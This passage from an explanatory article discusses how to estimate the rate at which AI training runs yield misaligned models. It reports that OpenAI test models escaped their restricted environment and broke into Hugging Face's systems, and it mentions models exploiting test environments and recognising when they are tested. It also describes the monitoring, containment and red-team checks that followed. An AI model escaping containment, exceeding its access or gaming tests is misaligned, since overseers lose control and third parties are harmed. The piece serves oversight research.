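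Detecting rare failures also takes a lot of data. An error of 0.1 could hide a complete violation of one requirement in ten, and reducing it to 0.01 with this method takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A second method in the paper spreads the examples less evenly, so a tenfold gain in precision takes roughly a hundred times as many examples instead of a thousand. For a yes-or-no answer, the evaluator could use the zero-failure count instead. If a model meets all of 59 randomly drawn requirements, and the evaluator can measure each one accurately, then with 95% confidence the model violates at most 5% of 𝒯.

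### What developers require before large runs continue

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set new conditions for training. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, regardless of any plans for release.

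The conditions announced in August concerned security and monitoring. OpenAI kept many workloads for its Astra models paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. Help Net Security reports that automated systems now monitor models' activity during training and evaluations that involve tools, and that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. Repeating a training run once adds 100% to that run's compute.

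The guidelines of 29 September covered reinforcement learning under the headings of alignment training, containment and monitoring. They describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The newspaper mentions cleaner training data, penalties for exploiting the test environment, and limits on how often models may recognise that they are being tested, but it does not mention repeated runs.

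OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Those checks test whether the company can contain a badly behaved model, but they don't measure how often its training produces one.

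OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer to the question. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. As described, the reviews consider the model being reviewed and the safeguards around it. OpenAI also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. If containment works, a developer can proceed without knowing p, the chance that a fresh run fails, while a model is still in the laboratory. Knowing p matters more when the model gets wider access, because OpenAI describes alignment as increasingly important at that point.

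These accounts describe no requirement to run the same pipeline a second time. OpenAI may still repeat runs internally, and it has said it is working on a framework to codify its practices.

Outside evaluators may soon be able to ask developers about their training processes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to some form of this. The paper wants evaluators to examine, among other things, whether current alignment techniques will remain effective for more capable models. That question concerns the training process as well as any one model. Access to internal records could also help estimate p directly, because a developer's abandoned and restarted runs are trials it has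 already paid for. Outsiders who see only the released models have no record of those runs.
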